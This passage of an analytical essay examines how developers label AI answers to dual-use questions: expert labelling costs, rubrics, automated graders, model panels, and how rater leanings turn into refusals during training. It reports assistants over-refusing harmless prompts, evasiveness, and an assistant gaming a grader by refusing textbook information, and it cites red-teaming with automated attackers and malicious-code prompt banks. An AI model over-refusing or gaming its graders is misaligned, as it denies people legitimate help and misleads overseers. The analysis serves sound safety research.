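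Researchers could also use a trial to test the raters. Hong and colleagues recorded what participants asked the models and how far each person got. Generalists and experts could label the saved answers for uplift without knowing the outcome, and researchers could then check whose labels better predicted which participants advanced. Someone would first have to find the points in the transcripts where advice changed what a participant did, and METR's author lists spotting wrong advice in hundreds of pages as an unsolved practical problem in running these trials.

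## What expert labels cost and how rubrics and automated graders stretch them

A developer who can't run a trial for every answer has to pay people to judge the answers. The price depends mostly on how long an expert takes, which for Li and colleagues was 2.71 hours per answer, including review.

### The price of 10,000 answers

Li and colleagues report hours but not pay, so any price needs an assumed hourly rate. The crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study earned a median of more than £13 an hour, while those who labelled videos for MetaHarm earned about $6.70 an hour. The top salary in OpenAI's advertisement for a researcher in biological and chemical risks, $455,000, comes to about $219 an hour for a 40-hour week. A doctoral candidate working on contract would presumably cost much less. The figures below assume $100 an hour for experts and $5 an answer for generalists, based on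 15 minutes at $20 an hour.

A label made as carefully as SciHazard's takes 2.71 hours, which costs $271 at $100 an hour. At that rate, 10,000 labels would cost $2.71 million and take one person about 13 years of full-time work. Three experts annotated every answer, and if each spent the 1.47 hours that Li and colleagues give for annotation, the total rises to 5.65 hours per answer, or $5.65 million for 10,000 answers. METR's author puts the cost of one biology benchmark at $2.9 million.

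A developer could save most of this money by having generalists read all the answers and pass the worrying ones to experts. Suppose that 2% of the answers, or 200, give real uplift, and that the generalists pass on 10% of all the answers, including 60% of the dangerous ones. The generalists cost $50,000 and the experts cost $271,000 for the 1,000 answers they receive, but 80 of the 200 dangerous answers never reach an expert.

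The raters in the last row of the table are more cautious. Like the generalist in the earlier invented example, they catch four in five dangerous answers and wrongly flag about a quarter of the harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Answers experts read | Total cost | Dangerous answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts label everything | 10,000 | $2,710,000 | 0 |
| Generalists pass on 10% | 1,000 | $321,000 | 80 |
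| Cautious generalists pass on about 26% | 2,556 | $743,000 | 40 |

The zero in the first row assumes that experts never err, which is doubtful given the evidence that they disagree. A different hourly rate would change the cost of the experts proportionally but wouldn't change the number of answers missed. Finding the last dangerous answers costs much more than finding the first. The cautious generalists find 40 more than the others at roughly $10,500 each, and experts used throughout in their place find the final 40 at about $49,000 each.

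The 60% in this example is a guess, since nobody has measured how often generalists catch answers that give uplift. The answers they miss are also unlikely to be random. Generalists are most likely to miss answers like the four plain sentences about the clinic's booking software, so the expert labels would include few of the dangerous answers that generalists can't recognize. Collecting more labels the same way wouldn't fix this.

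To measure the gap, the developer could have experts read a random sample of the answers that the generalists let through. In the 10% arrangement, reading 500 of the remaining 9,000 answers would cost $135,500, and the sample would contain about four dangerous ones. From those four, the developer could conclude only that the generalists had missed between 20 and 180 dangerous answers in the 9,000. Because dangerous answers are rare, an audit precise enough to be useful may cost as much as the labelling.

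### What a rubric is worth

Experts can also write their judgement down, so that one hour of their time guides many labels. The benefit is easiest to see in SciHazard, where the same people scored the same answers with and without detailed definitions. Averaging several raters makes a score more repeatable, by an amount that the Spearman–Brown formula estimates:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{k\,\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\,\alpha}$$

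Here $\alpha$ is the agreement between single raters, and $\alpha_k$ is the expected agreement between averages of $k$ raters' scores. Li and colleagues' experts agreed at 0.568 on a single score for overall harm, so the average of three such scores should reach about 0.80. Single experts who scored only executability, with a written definition for each level, agreed at 0.811. By this estimate, the definitions improved agreement about as much as adding two experts, which would cost another $294 per answer. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because executability is a narrower question than harm. High agreement also doesn't guarantee that the scores are correct.

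A rubric saves the most work when raters can look up a grade instead of judging it directly, as they can with Li and colleagues' grid for the severity of a question. The rater places the question in one of four tiers of legal control, from unregulated materials to the most tightly restricted agents, and at one of four levels of apparent intent, from defence to explicit weaponisation. Those two placements determine which of five severity grades the question gets. A question with a defensive purpose gets the lowest grade, whatever the substance. A question about optimising a process, with some offensive lean, gets 2 if the material is unregulated and 5 if it is in the strictest tier. An explicit request for a weapon gets at least 3.

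That probably explains why the three language models that graded severity matched the experts so well, with a weighted kappa of 0.96. The experts used the same grid, so the match shows that models can apply the rules as experts do, but not that the rules are right. The intent levels depend on how a question is worded, so a thief who typed the clinic manager's question word for word would get the same grade.

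### Giving the rubric to non-experts and to models

If a rubric contains the experts' knowledge, other graders might be able to apply it. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which RAND researchers asked 11 language models for instructions for common laboratory techniques that someone could use to make stand-ins for biological threats. Another model then graded the instructions against rubrics the researchers had written. In preliminary checks, the automated grader reached "parity with human experts". The researchers say they need a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions, and that their rubrics still have trouble with things like the order of the steps.

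*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), by a second RAND team, reused 48 of the biology questions, each with an answer from Mistral-7B, a small open model. Each question has its own rubric of 1 to 22 criteria. Three biologists with doctorates had graded each answer, and the team treated their average grade as correct. Three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology then graded all 48 answers from the same rubrics in about four hours, without searching the web. Several language models also graded the answers from these rubrics.

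The table shows how far each grader's scores were from the experts' on average, as a share of the scale. On a list of ten criteria, a 20% error would mean miscounting by two. The last column covers a second method, in which the model checked one criterion at a time and added up the results.

| Grader | Whole rubric at once | One criterion at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistants | 18.7% | |
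| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% |

Dev and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence on generalists in dual-use biology, and it is fairly encouraging. People who knew little biology used an expert's list to grade answers in about five minutes each, and their grades were within a fifth of the scale of the experts' grades. GPT-4.1 did at least as well. It led by 5.3 percentage points in a simple comparison, but by only 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant, after adjusting for differences between individual graders. The human part involved three people and 48 answers, and Dev and colleagues describe it as a small, preliminary pilot.

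The weakest model did worse than the research assistants when it applied the whole rubric at once, and much better when it applied the criteria one at a time. Larger models did not benefit from separating the criteria. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to apply many criteria at once, though the study's intervals are wide enough that some of these differences could be due to chance.

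In the same study, having a model improve the rubric usually didn't help and sometimes made grading much worse. On HarmBench, a set of human-labeled answers to harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error was 9.8% with the original rubric. It rose to 43.6% after a model rewrote the rubric in more detail, and to 23.5% after a model broke it into weighted sub-criteria. A developer who lets a model expand an expert's rubric therefore needs to check the new version against the experts again.

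The quality of a rubric limits any grader that works from it. The biologists had written separate criteria for each of the 48 questions, but a developer training an assistant needs labels for thousands of different questions, and writing a rubric for each could take an expert as long as labelling the answer. Rubrics can also be dangerous, because a list of what a correct answer must include is close to being the answer. Dev and colleagues withheld the biology rubrics because they contain sensitive content. A company could hardly distribute such rubrics to a large pool of contractors, but it can give them to a model on its own servers.

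Counting the rubric criteria an answer meets measures whether the answer is correct and complete. The score doesn't depend on how much of the answer is already public, so a complete answer copied from a textbook would get full marks.

The main attraction of automated graders is their low price. Dev and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as their research assistants, and less than a four-hundredth as much as the same people would have cost at crowd-work rates. At a four-hundredth of $5 per answer, a first pass over 10,000 answers would cost about $125. This would save less than a sixth of the $321,000 in the worked example, because most of that money goes to the experts who read the 1,000 answers passed on. Making the first pass more accurate would be worth more than making it cheaper. OpenAI's reasoning monitor for ChatGPT agent caught 83.8% of the responses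 that biologists had judged unsafe, in a test made of hard cases. A first reader with the same success rate would miss 32 of the 200 dangerous answers instead of 80. The cost of the experts would then depend on how many harmless answers the monitor also passed on, which can't be estimated from that test.

### How SciHazard's automated score works

Li and colleagues built a grader that doesn't need an expert to write criteria for every question. It estimates the same two qualities their experts scored, executability and net-new risk, each on a scale of 1 to 4.

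To estimate executability, a language model reads the question and some search results and, before seeing the answer, writes ten requirements that a workable answer must meet. These cover the materials and conditions, the steps, and the signs that the procedure has worked. The model marks a requirement as a "blocker" if the whole procedure fails without it. It then scores the answer against each requirement from 1 to 5, and looks again with extra keywords wherever the score was 2 or less. A fixed rule turns these scores into a level and caps the level of any answer that fails a blocker. Finally, the model reviews the result and, according to the detailed specification, can move it by at most one level.

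The estimate of net-new risk starts with the claims and searches described earlier. A fixed rule then counts the claims that are hard to find, giving more weight to those that contribute most directly to harm, and the claims that someone would have to piece together from many sources. A final review, also limited to one level, checks whether the answer has combined scattered public facts into a harmful procedure that would be hard to reconstruct.

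The harm score combines both estimates with the severity of the question:

$$S = H \cdot R \cdot \frac{E + N}{8}$$

$H$ is the severity grade from 1 to 5, $E$ is executability and $N$ is net-new risk. $R$ is 0 if the assistant refused and 1 if it answered. A separate check for refusals matched Li and colleagues' hand labels on 498 of 500 responses.

On the 173 expert-rated answers, the automated score agreed with the experts' composite score at a weighted kappa of 0.774. This measure counts an error of two levels four times as much as an error of one. Four existing grading methods, run on the same underlying model, scored between 0.147 and 0.407. The comparison favours the new method, because Li and colleagues used their own formula, which the designers of the other methods had never seen, to turn the experts' ratings into the score that every method had to match.

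The separate ratings are a fairer test. When Gemini 3.1 Pro read an answer and assigned it a level, it agreed with the experts at 0.548 on executability and 0.397 on net-new risk. With the checklist and the searches, the same model reached 0.764 and 0.722, within about 0.06 of the experts' agreement with one another. Agreement on net-new risk improved more, which makes sense, since a model can't tell how public a fact is without searching for it. The method also works without a very large model. Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, did almost as well as Gemini, but the older GPT-4o mini reached only 0.541 and 0.551.

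Li and colleagues' result seems to conflict with the RAND finding that breaking a rubric into parts makes grading worse, but the two teams used different methods. At RAND, a model subdivided a general rubric without adding information about the subject. In SciHazard, experts defined the two qualities, and the grader collected new evidence for each. The gain probably came more from the evidence than from the division.

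The formula can overrate answers that give little or no uplift. The wrong answer in the clinic's case describes an invented procedure, which should score 1 for executability, but the grader may mistake the invented details for rare ones and score the answer 4 for net-new risk. Li and colleagues' experts set false science aside before scoring, but the automated estimate of net-new risk has no equivalent step. A sound procedure found in every textbook would score 4 for executability and 1 for net-new risk. Both answers would get five-eighths of the maximum for their question, though the first gives no uplift and the second gives very little. Multiplying the two scores instead would bring both answers down to a quarter of the maximum.

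The earlier test with altered values supports the same conclusion. Li and colleagues' score fell by 27% when the procedures could no longer work. Every rival method responded less well, but the useless procedures still kept almost three-quarters of their score.

Severity also strongly affects the score. On a question of the highest severity, an answer that lacks nearly all the critical steps and contains only common knowledge gets the minimum for both qualities but still scores 1.25. A complete and novel answer to a question of the lowest severity scores 1, and any refusal scores 0. This may not matter much for ranking whole models, but as a label for single answers, the score partly reflects the topic, and an assistant could improve its score by refusing to give textbook information.

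The check against experts covers only high-risk questions, so it gives little evidence of how the grader would treat the harmless questions that make up most of an assistant's work. The high-risk questions are spread over as many as 12 subjects, so chemistry, biology and computer science may have had about 14 answers each.

### The right order on the wrong scale

An automated grader can rank answers roughly correctly and still give nearly all of them the wrong score. In *FUSE*, GPT-4o mini gave two kinds of score from 0 to 100. The defence score measures how well a model resisted an automated attacker over five rounds, so higher is safer. The harm score measures how actionable an answer is, so higher is worse. Three specialists in chemical and biological safety scored 50 items of each kind without seeing the grader's scores.

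The specialists agreed closely with one another, and the grader ranked the items much as they did, with rank correlations of 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for harm. But its scores were higher than theirs by 23.8 points on defence and 18.4 on harm, so it made models look more resistant to attack and their answers look more harmful.

The grader's error depends on how dangerous the item is, so subtracting a constant would not correct it. The table gives the median gap between the grader and the specialists, grouped by the specialists' majority verdict.

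| Specialists' verdict | Gap on defence | Gap on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | +3.5 | +31.7 |
| Borderline | +33.2 | +25.5 |
| Unsafe | +46.0 | +2.3 |

The grader's harm scores were nearly right for unsafe answers but far too high for safe ones, so harmless answers scored close to dangerous ones. With a cut-off of 50, the average answer would pass on the specialists' scores (42) and fail on the grader's (60). An assistant trained to stay under that cut-off on the grader's scores would learn to withhold much that the specialists considered safe. The grader's defence scores erred in the opposite direction and would give a developer the most false reassurance about the conversations that had gone worst.

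The rubric may have caused some of the error on harm. It has four parts, each worth up to 25 points, and its guide gives 10 points for textbook level but 15 for common knowledge. A grader that followed the guide literally could therefore give 60 points to an answer containing only common knowledge, which is close to the grader's average of 60.4. The specialists probably relied on their own sense of the scale. Using GPT-4o mini as the grader may also have contributed, since it was the weakest of the three models Li and colleagues tried.

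The specialists agreed least on the part of the rubric closest to uplift, which scores how far an answer goes beyond what is publicly documented. Two of them gave average marks of 4.4 and 4.1 out of 25, and the third gave 9.8. Their alpha on this part was 0.535, while Li and colleagues' experts reached 0.768 on net-new risk. SciHazard's experts checked each answer against the literature and the web before scoring, and SciHazard defined each level of net-new risk by how hard the information would be to obtain elsewhere. FUSE's guide uses one set of short descriptions for all four parts of its rubric.

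A small set of expert scores can help correct an automated grader's scale. FUSE used such a set to fit a curve that converts the grader's scores into expert scores while keeping their order. The conversion lowered the average harm scores of the 12 models tested from a range of 69 to 78 to a range of about 52 to 56, and hardly changed the order of the models. Single answers are harder to correct than averages. In 95% of cases the grader's harm score was between 14 points below and 50 points above the specialists' average, and one curve can't remove differences that vary so much between answers. A developer would also have to refit the curve after changing the grader, and probably after the assistant's style changed.

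### Panels of models

If one model grades in peculiar ways, a developer can ask several models and take the majority label. Suppose each of five models mislabels 10% of items, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority will be wrong only when at least three models make the same mistake on an item, which happens about 0.9% of the time. If all five always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and the four extra graders add cost without improving accuracy.

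In FUSE, five other models rescored 360 of the harm answers that GPT-4o mini had graded, and their scores correlated with GPT-4o mini's at only 0.42 to 0.58. Their defence scores agreed much better, with most correlations around 0.8. GPT-4o mini also scored answers from OpenAI's own GPT models 7.9 points higher for harm than the other graders did on average, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points higher for other companies' models. A panel of models from several companies would dilute this kind of tendency.

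The largest exercise of this sort in cybersecurity is a bank of requests for malicious software. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, collected 3,133 requests from four public test sets and had five models label each one. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, and two specialise in programming. They labelled a request as code if it asked for a working program, and as knowledge if it asked for an explanation, a plan or instructions in words. Each request received the majority label. The released bank has 1,554 requests for code, with 388 requests for knowledge as a comparison set.

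The five models agreed very closely, with a kappa of 0.876. Young and Moody calculated it on the 2,488 requests for which all five gave a usable label, leaving out those where at least one model returned an error or something unreadable. Agreement varied by test set. It was perfect on one set of only code requests, while kappa was 0.775 on the set with the most borderline cases. On another set of only code requests, the models agreed almost completely but kappa was about zero, which can happen when nearly every label is the same.

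Young and Moody acknowledge that they have no human labels for comparison. They cite an earlier study of safety in conversations, in which GPT-4's ratings correlated with the reference labels at 0.59 and the median human annotator's at 0.51, but that was a different task. They chose models from several companies to reduce shared mistakes, but agreement alone can't show that this worked. The two models in the panel that agreed most closely, at 0.942, were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which come from different companies.

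The models agreed partly because the question was simple. In a pilot, Young and Moody also allowed the labels "mixed" and "unclear", and the models agreed less, mostly because they differed over which requests were mixed. Removing those options raised agreement by hiding the uncertainty. That is sensible for a clean test set, but a developer who wants to know which requests need an expert would want to keep those labels.

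The labels also don't measure uplift. Young and Moody's rule classifies a request to write a simple keylogger (a program that records what someone types) as code, and a request to explain how keyloggers work and how to deploy them as knowledge. The explanation might help an intruder more than the program, which anyone could find with a search. In the clinic's case, the manager asks for knowledge, yet one possible answer identifies a real, unpublished fault in four sentences without any code. A rater who took "knowledge" to mean "safe" would approve that answer.

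Panels may be more useful for deciding where to send experts than for replacing them. Young and Moody found 318 requests for which all five models gave usable labels but did not agree. These were about 10% of the total, the same share that the generalists passed on in the worked example. An expert could read only the requests on which the models disagreed. Li and colleagues similarly sent ties and refusals from their three severity graders to human specialists. Refusals are a practical problem here because a grader that won't discuss a dangerous question can't label it.

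If experts saw only the disputed items, they would miss any mistake that all the models share, so they would also need to check some of the unanimous labels. For labels as simple as code or knowledge, a security specialist who read one request a minute could check 300 of these in five hours, for $500 at the rate assumed above. Judging uplift costs far more, because the expert has to read and test an answer. At SciHazard's pace, checking 300 answers would cost $81,300.

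## How raters' labels turn into refusals during training

Averaging many cheap labels cancels random mistakes but not a leaning that the raters share. Training strengthens that leaning, so raters who only lean towards refusals can produce an assistant that almost always refuses.

### A hundred sensitive-sounding questions

Suppose a developer collects 100 questions that sound sensitive, and full answers to 10 of them would help someone cause harm. For each question, raters choose between a full answer and a refusal. Raters who react to the topic prefer the refusal 70% of the time, whether or not the question is one of those 10.

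Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two replies' scores depends only on $p$, the share of raters who preferred the refusal:

$$r(\text{refusal}) - r(\text{answer}) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

When raters choose the refusal over the full answer 70% of the time, the refusal scores 0.85 higher on every question. An assistant that learns to get the highest score it can will then refuse all 100 questions, including the 90 harmless ones, even though raters chose the full answer 30% of the time.

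Partly informed raters might prefer the refusal 80% of the time when the answer gives uplift and 55% of the time when it is harmless. On the harmless questions, the gap between the refusal's score and the answer's shrinks to 0.20, but the refusal still scores higher, so the assistant refuses all 100 questions. If expert raters prefer the refusal 95% of the time when the answer gives uplift and 5% of the time when it is harmless, the assistant refuses 10 questions, all correctly.

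| Raters | Prefer refusal on the 10 questions with uplift | Prefer refusal on the 90 harmless questions | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic raters | 70% | 70% | 100 |
| Partly informed raters | 80% | 55% | 100 |
| Experts | 95% | 5% | 10 |

The partly informed raters' labels do separate the dangerous questions from the harmless ones, since the refusal leads by 1.39 points on the dangerous questions and by only 0.20 on the harmless ones. If the developer added a bonus of 0.8 to every full answer, these labels would lead to the same 10 refusals as the experts' labels, but the developer would need some trustworthy labels to choose the size of the bonus. No bonus can correct the topic raters' labels, because the refusal leads by the same amount on every question.

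The percentages are invented, and the example is greatly simplified. It assumes that every question has only two possible replies and gets the same number of labels, that the assistant maximises its score completely, and that the reward model fits the labels exactly. The last assumption is demanding, because the reward model must distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones to score them differently. If it couldn't distinguish between the 100 questions, it would learn the experts' average preference, which is 14% for refusals, and the assistant would answer everything, including the 10 dangerous questions.

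### Why a slight majority is enough

Developers don't normally let an assistant maximise its score without limit. They add a penalty that grows as the assistant drifts away from the model it started as. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out where training settles under this penalty when there are two possible replies:

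$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is how often the trained assistant gives reply $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is how often the starting model gave it, $p$ is the share of raters who prefer it, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises $p$ to a power between 10 and 100. In their example, 80% of raters prefer one reply, and at a $\beta$ of 0.1 the trained assistant gives it 99.9999% of the time.

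If the starting model was equally likely to answer or refuse, a 55% preference for refusal becomes an 88% refusal rate at a $\beta$ of 0.1, and practically 100% at 0.01. With the stronger penalty ($\beta$ = 0.1), the partly informed raters' labels would produce about 89 refusals instead of 100, while the topic raters' labels would produce practically 100 at both values.

The starting model can reduce this effect. If it refused only 5% of the harmless questions, the 88% would fall to about 28%, although at a $\beta$ of 0.01 the assistant would still refuse nearly all of them. The starting model can also make the problem worse. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which the starting model has no chance of giving one of the replies and training leaves that chance at zero whatever the raters prefer. A developer who buys expert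 labels after an earlier round has taught the assistant to refuse everything may therefore need to train it on some written answers first.

Amplification helps when the majority is right. The partly informed raters approve a dangerous answer one time in five, and training removes nearly all of those mistakes. Slocum and colleagues propose a method that can make an assistant match the raters' proportions instead, but here the assistant would then refuse 55% of the harmless questions and answer 20% of the dangerous ones. They accept that giving the majority some extra weight helps when raters disagree at random. They cite a 37% disagreement rate between raters in the preference data they trained on, and other researchers attribute much of that disagreement to noise. Amplification does harm when raters tend to make the same mistake, as they do when they judge by topic.

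### How many labels must come from experts

A developer can mix expert labels with cheaper ones. If experts supply a share $q$ of the labels and topic raters supply the rest, the refusal wins this share of the comparisons on the harmless questions:

$$0.70(1-q) + 0.05q$$

This falls below half once $q$ exceeds about 31%, and the assistant answers the 90 harmless questions only above that point. If partly informed raters supplied the rest of the labels, experts would need to provide just over 10%. Using partly informed generalists therefore greatly reduces the expert time needed, even though their labels alone would produce the same 100 refusals as the topic raters' labels.

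With a penalty, refusals of harmless questions fall more gradually as experts supply more of the labels. At a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a starting model with no preference, the assistant would still refuse about half of these questions when experts supplied 31% of the labels. Experts would have to supply about 42% to bring refusals below 5%. At the prices assumed earlier, $271 for an expert label and $5 for a generalist's, 10,000 labels with 31% from experts would cost about $875,000, roughly a third of the cost of using only experts.

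These shares assume that the developer trains on every label separately. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes a different practice as standard, in which the developer takes the majority vote of several raters. Suppose two topic raters and one expert judge each comparison. The expert supplies a third of the labels, which would be enough if the developer kept them separate, because the refusal would win only 48% of the comparisons on harmless questions and the assistant would answer. Under majority voting, however, both topic raters choose the refusal on 49% of the harmless questions and outvote the expert, and on another 2% the expert joins one of them. The refusal therefore wins 51% of the majority votes, and an assistant that fully maximises its score refuses all 90 harmless questions.

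Majority voting also hides why raters disagree. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three causes in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*. Raters may misunderstand the task and need better training, the policy may be vague and need rewriting, or raters may hold different values, which the developer has to decide how to accommodate. A generalist who misjudges uplift best fits the first cause, but more training in the instructions won't supply the missing knowledge of chemistry.

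### Dangerous answers in ordinary words

All 100 questions in the example sound sensitive, so topic raters could err only by preferring refusals too often. The example could also include 10 questions that contain no alarming words but whose full answers give uplift, as the four plain sentences about the clinic's booking software did. If topic raters preferred the refusal on these questions only 10% of the time, the assistant would learn to answer all 10.

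Experts would have to supply about 47% of the labels on these questions before the assistant refused them, compared with 31% for the over-refused ones. The developer is also less likely to send them to an expert, because their wording doesn't suggest that they need one. A safety test made of alarming questions would not reveal the problem, because the assistant would refuse every dangerous question in it but still answer an intruder who wrote politely and plainly.

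### What developers reported from 2022 to 2024

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, warned that a model taught to refuse some requests could "over-generalize and refuse innocuous instructions". This was a prediction, because OpenAI had told the raters who labelled its training data to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness, and it was still exploring how to train refusals.

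In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) report that Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could give evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. They attribute this to the labels, because evasiveness "was rewarded as a response to harmful inputs by our crowdworkers".

The crowd workers may have been right about each harmful request they saw, but the assistant also learned to refuse questions that were merely controversial. Assistants can therefore learn to over-refuse even from raters who make few mistakes, if nothing in training shows them when not to refuse.

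Bai and colleagues kept human labels for helpfulness but had a language model judge which of two replies was less harmful, using about ten short written principles. When crowd workers later compared the finished models, the researchers told them to prefer the less evasive reply if both were equally harmless. That instruction changes what a preference label means, and it costs much less than hiring experts. But it helps only if the rater can tell that two replies are equally harmless, which is the hard part of judging a technical answer.

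According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), unwanted behaviour can arise when the instructions to labellers are "underspecified". The model may then give criminal advice, or it may refuse innocuous requests and hedge too much. In one example from the report, a user asks where to find cheap cigarettes. An early version of GPT-4 declined to say, and the later version gave a health warning followed by some places to look.

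To fix this, OpenAI had GPT-4 grade replies against a rubric during training. The rubric could, for example, distinguish between a well-written refusal, a rambling refusal, a reply with forbidden content and a safe answer. OpenAI rewarded refusals on requests for harmful content and answers on requests "guaranteed to be safe and answerable". Experts are still needed to sort the questions, because anyone can tell that the cigarette question belongs in the safe set, but it takes a virologist to place a virology question there.

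The same report describes more than 50 experts who tested the model in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, and says that training data gathered from them contributed to its safeguards. For example, OpenAI used extra data to train GPT-4 to refuse requests for help making dangerous chemicals. In that case expert input led to more refusals, and the report gives no example of an expert correcting an unnecessary refusal.

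### An assistant that refused everything

The best-documented case comes from *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), also from OpenAI. They trained an assistant partly on safety labels from annotators who knew the company's policy and had labelled similar prompts for months. For each prompt, an annotator collected four replies and rated them from 1 to 7. A perfect refusal got a 7 when the policy called for refusal, and a reply with forbidden content got a 1.

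The first assistant trained on this data refused every harmless prompt in the test set, and got a perfect score on safety. Mu and colleagues found that only about a third of the harmless prompts had an example refusal that annotators rated low. The data therefore contained three times as many well-rated refusals as badly rated ones. The safety labels made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but they were enough to make it score refusals of harmless prompts almost as highly as helpful answers.

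The reward model never learned that a refusal could be the wrong choice because the annotators had seldom been shown refusals alongside harmless answers, not because they had preferred the refusals. In the invented case, this would be like collecting labels on the 10 dangerous questions but few on the other 90. Expert raters would not have prevented this problem unless the developer had also given them refusals to reject.

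Mu and colleagues repaired the data by replacing one of the weaker replies to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. They then compared the assistant trained on the corrected labels with one trained using rule-based rewards, in which a language model checks each reply for simple features, such as an apology or a judgemental remark, and a formula turns the results into extra reward. Researchers who knew the policy well judged the replies without knowing which assistant had written them:

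| Assistant | Harmless prompts refused | Replies without forbidden content |
|---|---|---|
| No safety labels | 1.9% | 93.6% |
| Corrected human labels | 15.3% | 100% |
| Rule-based rewards | 3.0% | 97.3% |

Even with the repair, the assistant trained on human labels was the safest but also refused harmless prompts most often. The assistant trained with the rules came close to the best result on both measures. But the policy covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, and a model can easily check whether a reply contains an apology. Mu and colleagues say the method suits behaviour that developers can break into explicit, easily judged rules. Judging whether a laboratory protocol would work doesn't fit that description.

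Their choice of prompts also shows how the opposite error can go uncorrected. They found safety-related prompts with an automated moderation model, which detects requests for unsafe content. A dangerous question in ordinary words would probably not have entered the training set, so neither annotators nor rules could have corrected the answer.

### Labels that stop at the question

Some researchers deliberately build the topic into the label. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) had a language model record simple facts about each prompt, such as its topic and whether it asked for a method or for ordered steps, and whether each reply was a refusal and contained useful information. They then ranked the replies by eight written rules. If the topic was sensitive and the prompt asked for a method, a refusal counted as justified and any substantive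 answer as harmful.

Lyu and Rahmani achieved their aim of producing labels that others could trace and recompute, but their rules don't account for what an answer adds to public sources. If a clinic's manager asked how to check its booking software for faults, and the model classified the question as illegal activity, the rules would treat a general explanation, a useless procedure and a description of a real fault as equally harmful, and would rank all three below a refusal.

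Researchers trained a model on 465 pairs labelled this way, in five separate runs. On average, it refused 40.8% of 1,319 harmless prompts written to resemble unsafe ones, and 85.0% of 655 toxic prompts. The model may have refused some of the harmless prompts before this training, so the labels may not explain all of the 40.8%. The researchers detected refusals from patterns in the text, which doesn't show whether the remaining replies were safe or useful.

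Labels on questions and labels on answers can differ a great deal. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) collected 41,944 replies from seven open models to about 6,000 prompts that public datasets had already labelled malicious or benign. A language model then judged whether each reply went along with a malicious request. The two sets of labels agreed on 50.5% of the prompt-reply pairs, compared with about 47% expected by chance (kappa 0.06).

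The kappa makes the result look more dramatic than it is. When a model refuses a malicious request, the prompt is labelled malicious and the reply safe, so the labels disagree even though the model behaved well. At least 93% of the replies to malicious prompts were safe. In some of the source datasets, "malicious" also covers attempts to override a model's instructions, which may not ask for anything harmful. The models were fairly small, from 2 to 27 billion parameters. On 1,050 pairs that two people also labelled, agreement was still weak, with the prompt labels reaching a kappa of 0.27 with the automated judge and 0.24 and 0.17 with the two people.

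Mishra and colleagues show that a prompt's label doesn't determine whether a model's reply will be harmful. Only 509 prompts drew a harmful reply from any of the seven models, and only 18 drew one from all seven. A developer who trains refusals from prompt labels may therefore teach a model to refuse prompts it would never have answered harmfully. Measuring topic-based refusal directly would require collecting and labelling full answers to every prompt, because when a model refused, the corpus doesn't show how dangerous its answer would have been.

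Oesterling and colleagues point out that many safety datasets store a question and an answer together under a single safe-or-unsafe label. Raters told to judge only the answer may still judge the whole exchange without meaning to. A harmless answer to an alarming question can then be labeled unsafe, and the reward model learns to score it low.

They also predicted language models' safety labels with more than 80% accuracy from a simple record of which concepts a text contained, such as a weapon or a drug. A label that depended on uplift should be harder to predict this way, because the same concepts can appear in both a textbook paragraph and a working procedure. But dangerous answers probably mention such concepts more often, and 80% accuracy is less impressive if one label is much more common, so this is only weak evidence that the labels follow the topic.

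### Rewarding the answer

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with the safe-completions method, which was meant to judge the answer instead of the question. Yuan and colleagues designed it to address a weakness in their earlier training, under which o3 refused the blunt firework request but gave the same facts when the wording was neutral. GPT-5 withheld the details when given the neutral version. It explained why, referred the user to safety standards, manufacturers' data sheets and licensed professionals, and offered a general template for the calculation without numbers.

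OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. The old test was whether a prompt sought, or too closely resembled, "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing. The new test is whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm, which is close to a definition of uplift. A user can now get a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, but not targeted help. The assistant should still refuse a user who states a plan to cause harm, even if the information requested is general.

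Training has two stages. In the first, the assistant learns from worked examples to pick one of three responses, which are a full answer, a general answer within safe limits, or a refusal that offers alternatives. In the second, reward models score each reply for safety $s$ and helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1, and multiply them:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A dangerous reply gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it helps nobody. A refusal that suggests a useful alternative can still score well, so the assistant can get most of the reward without giving a full answer.

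Multiplying the scores doesn't help if the safety score is wrong. The table gives invented scores for four replies to the clinic's manager. One set of safety scores reflects uplift, and the other reflects how alarming each reply looks.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Reward if safety reflects uplift | Reward if safety reflects appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10 | 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10 |
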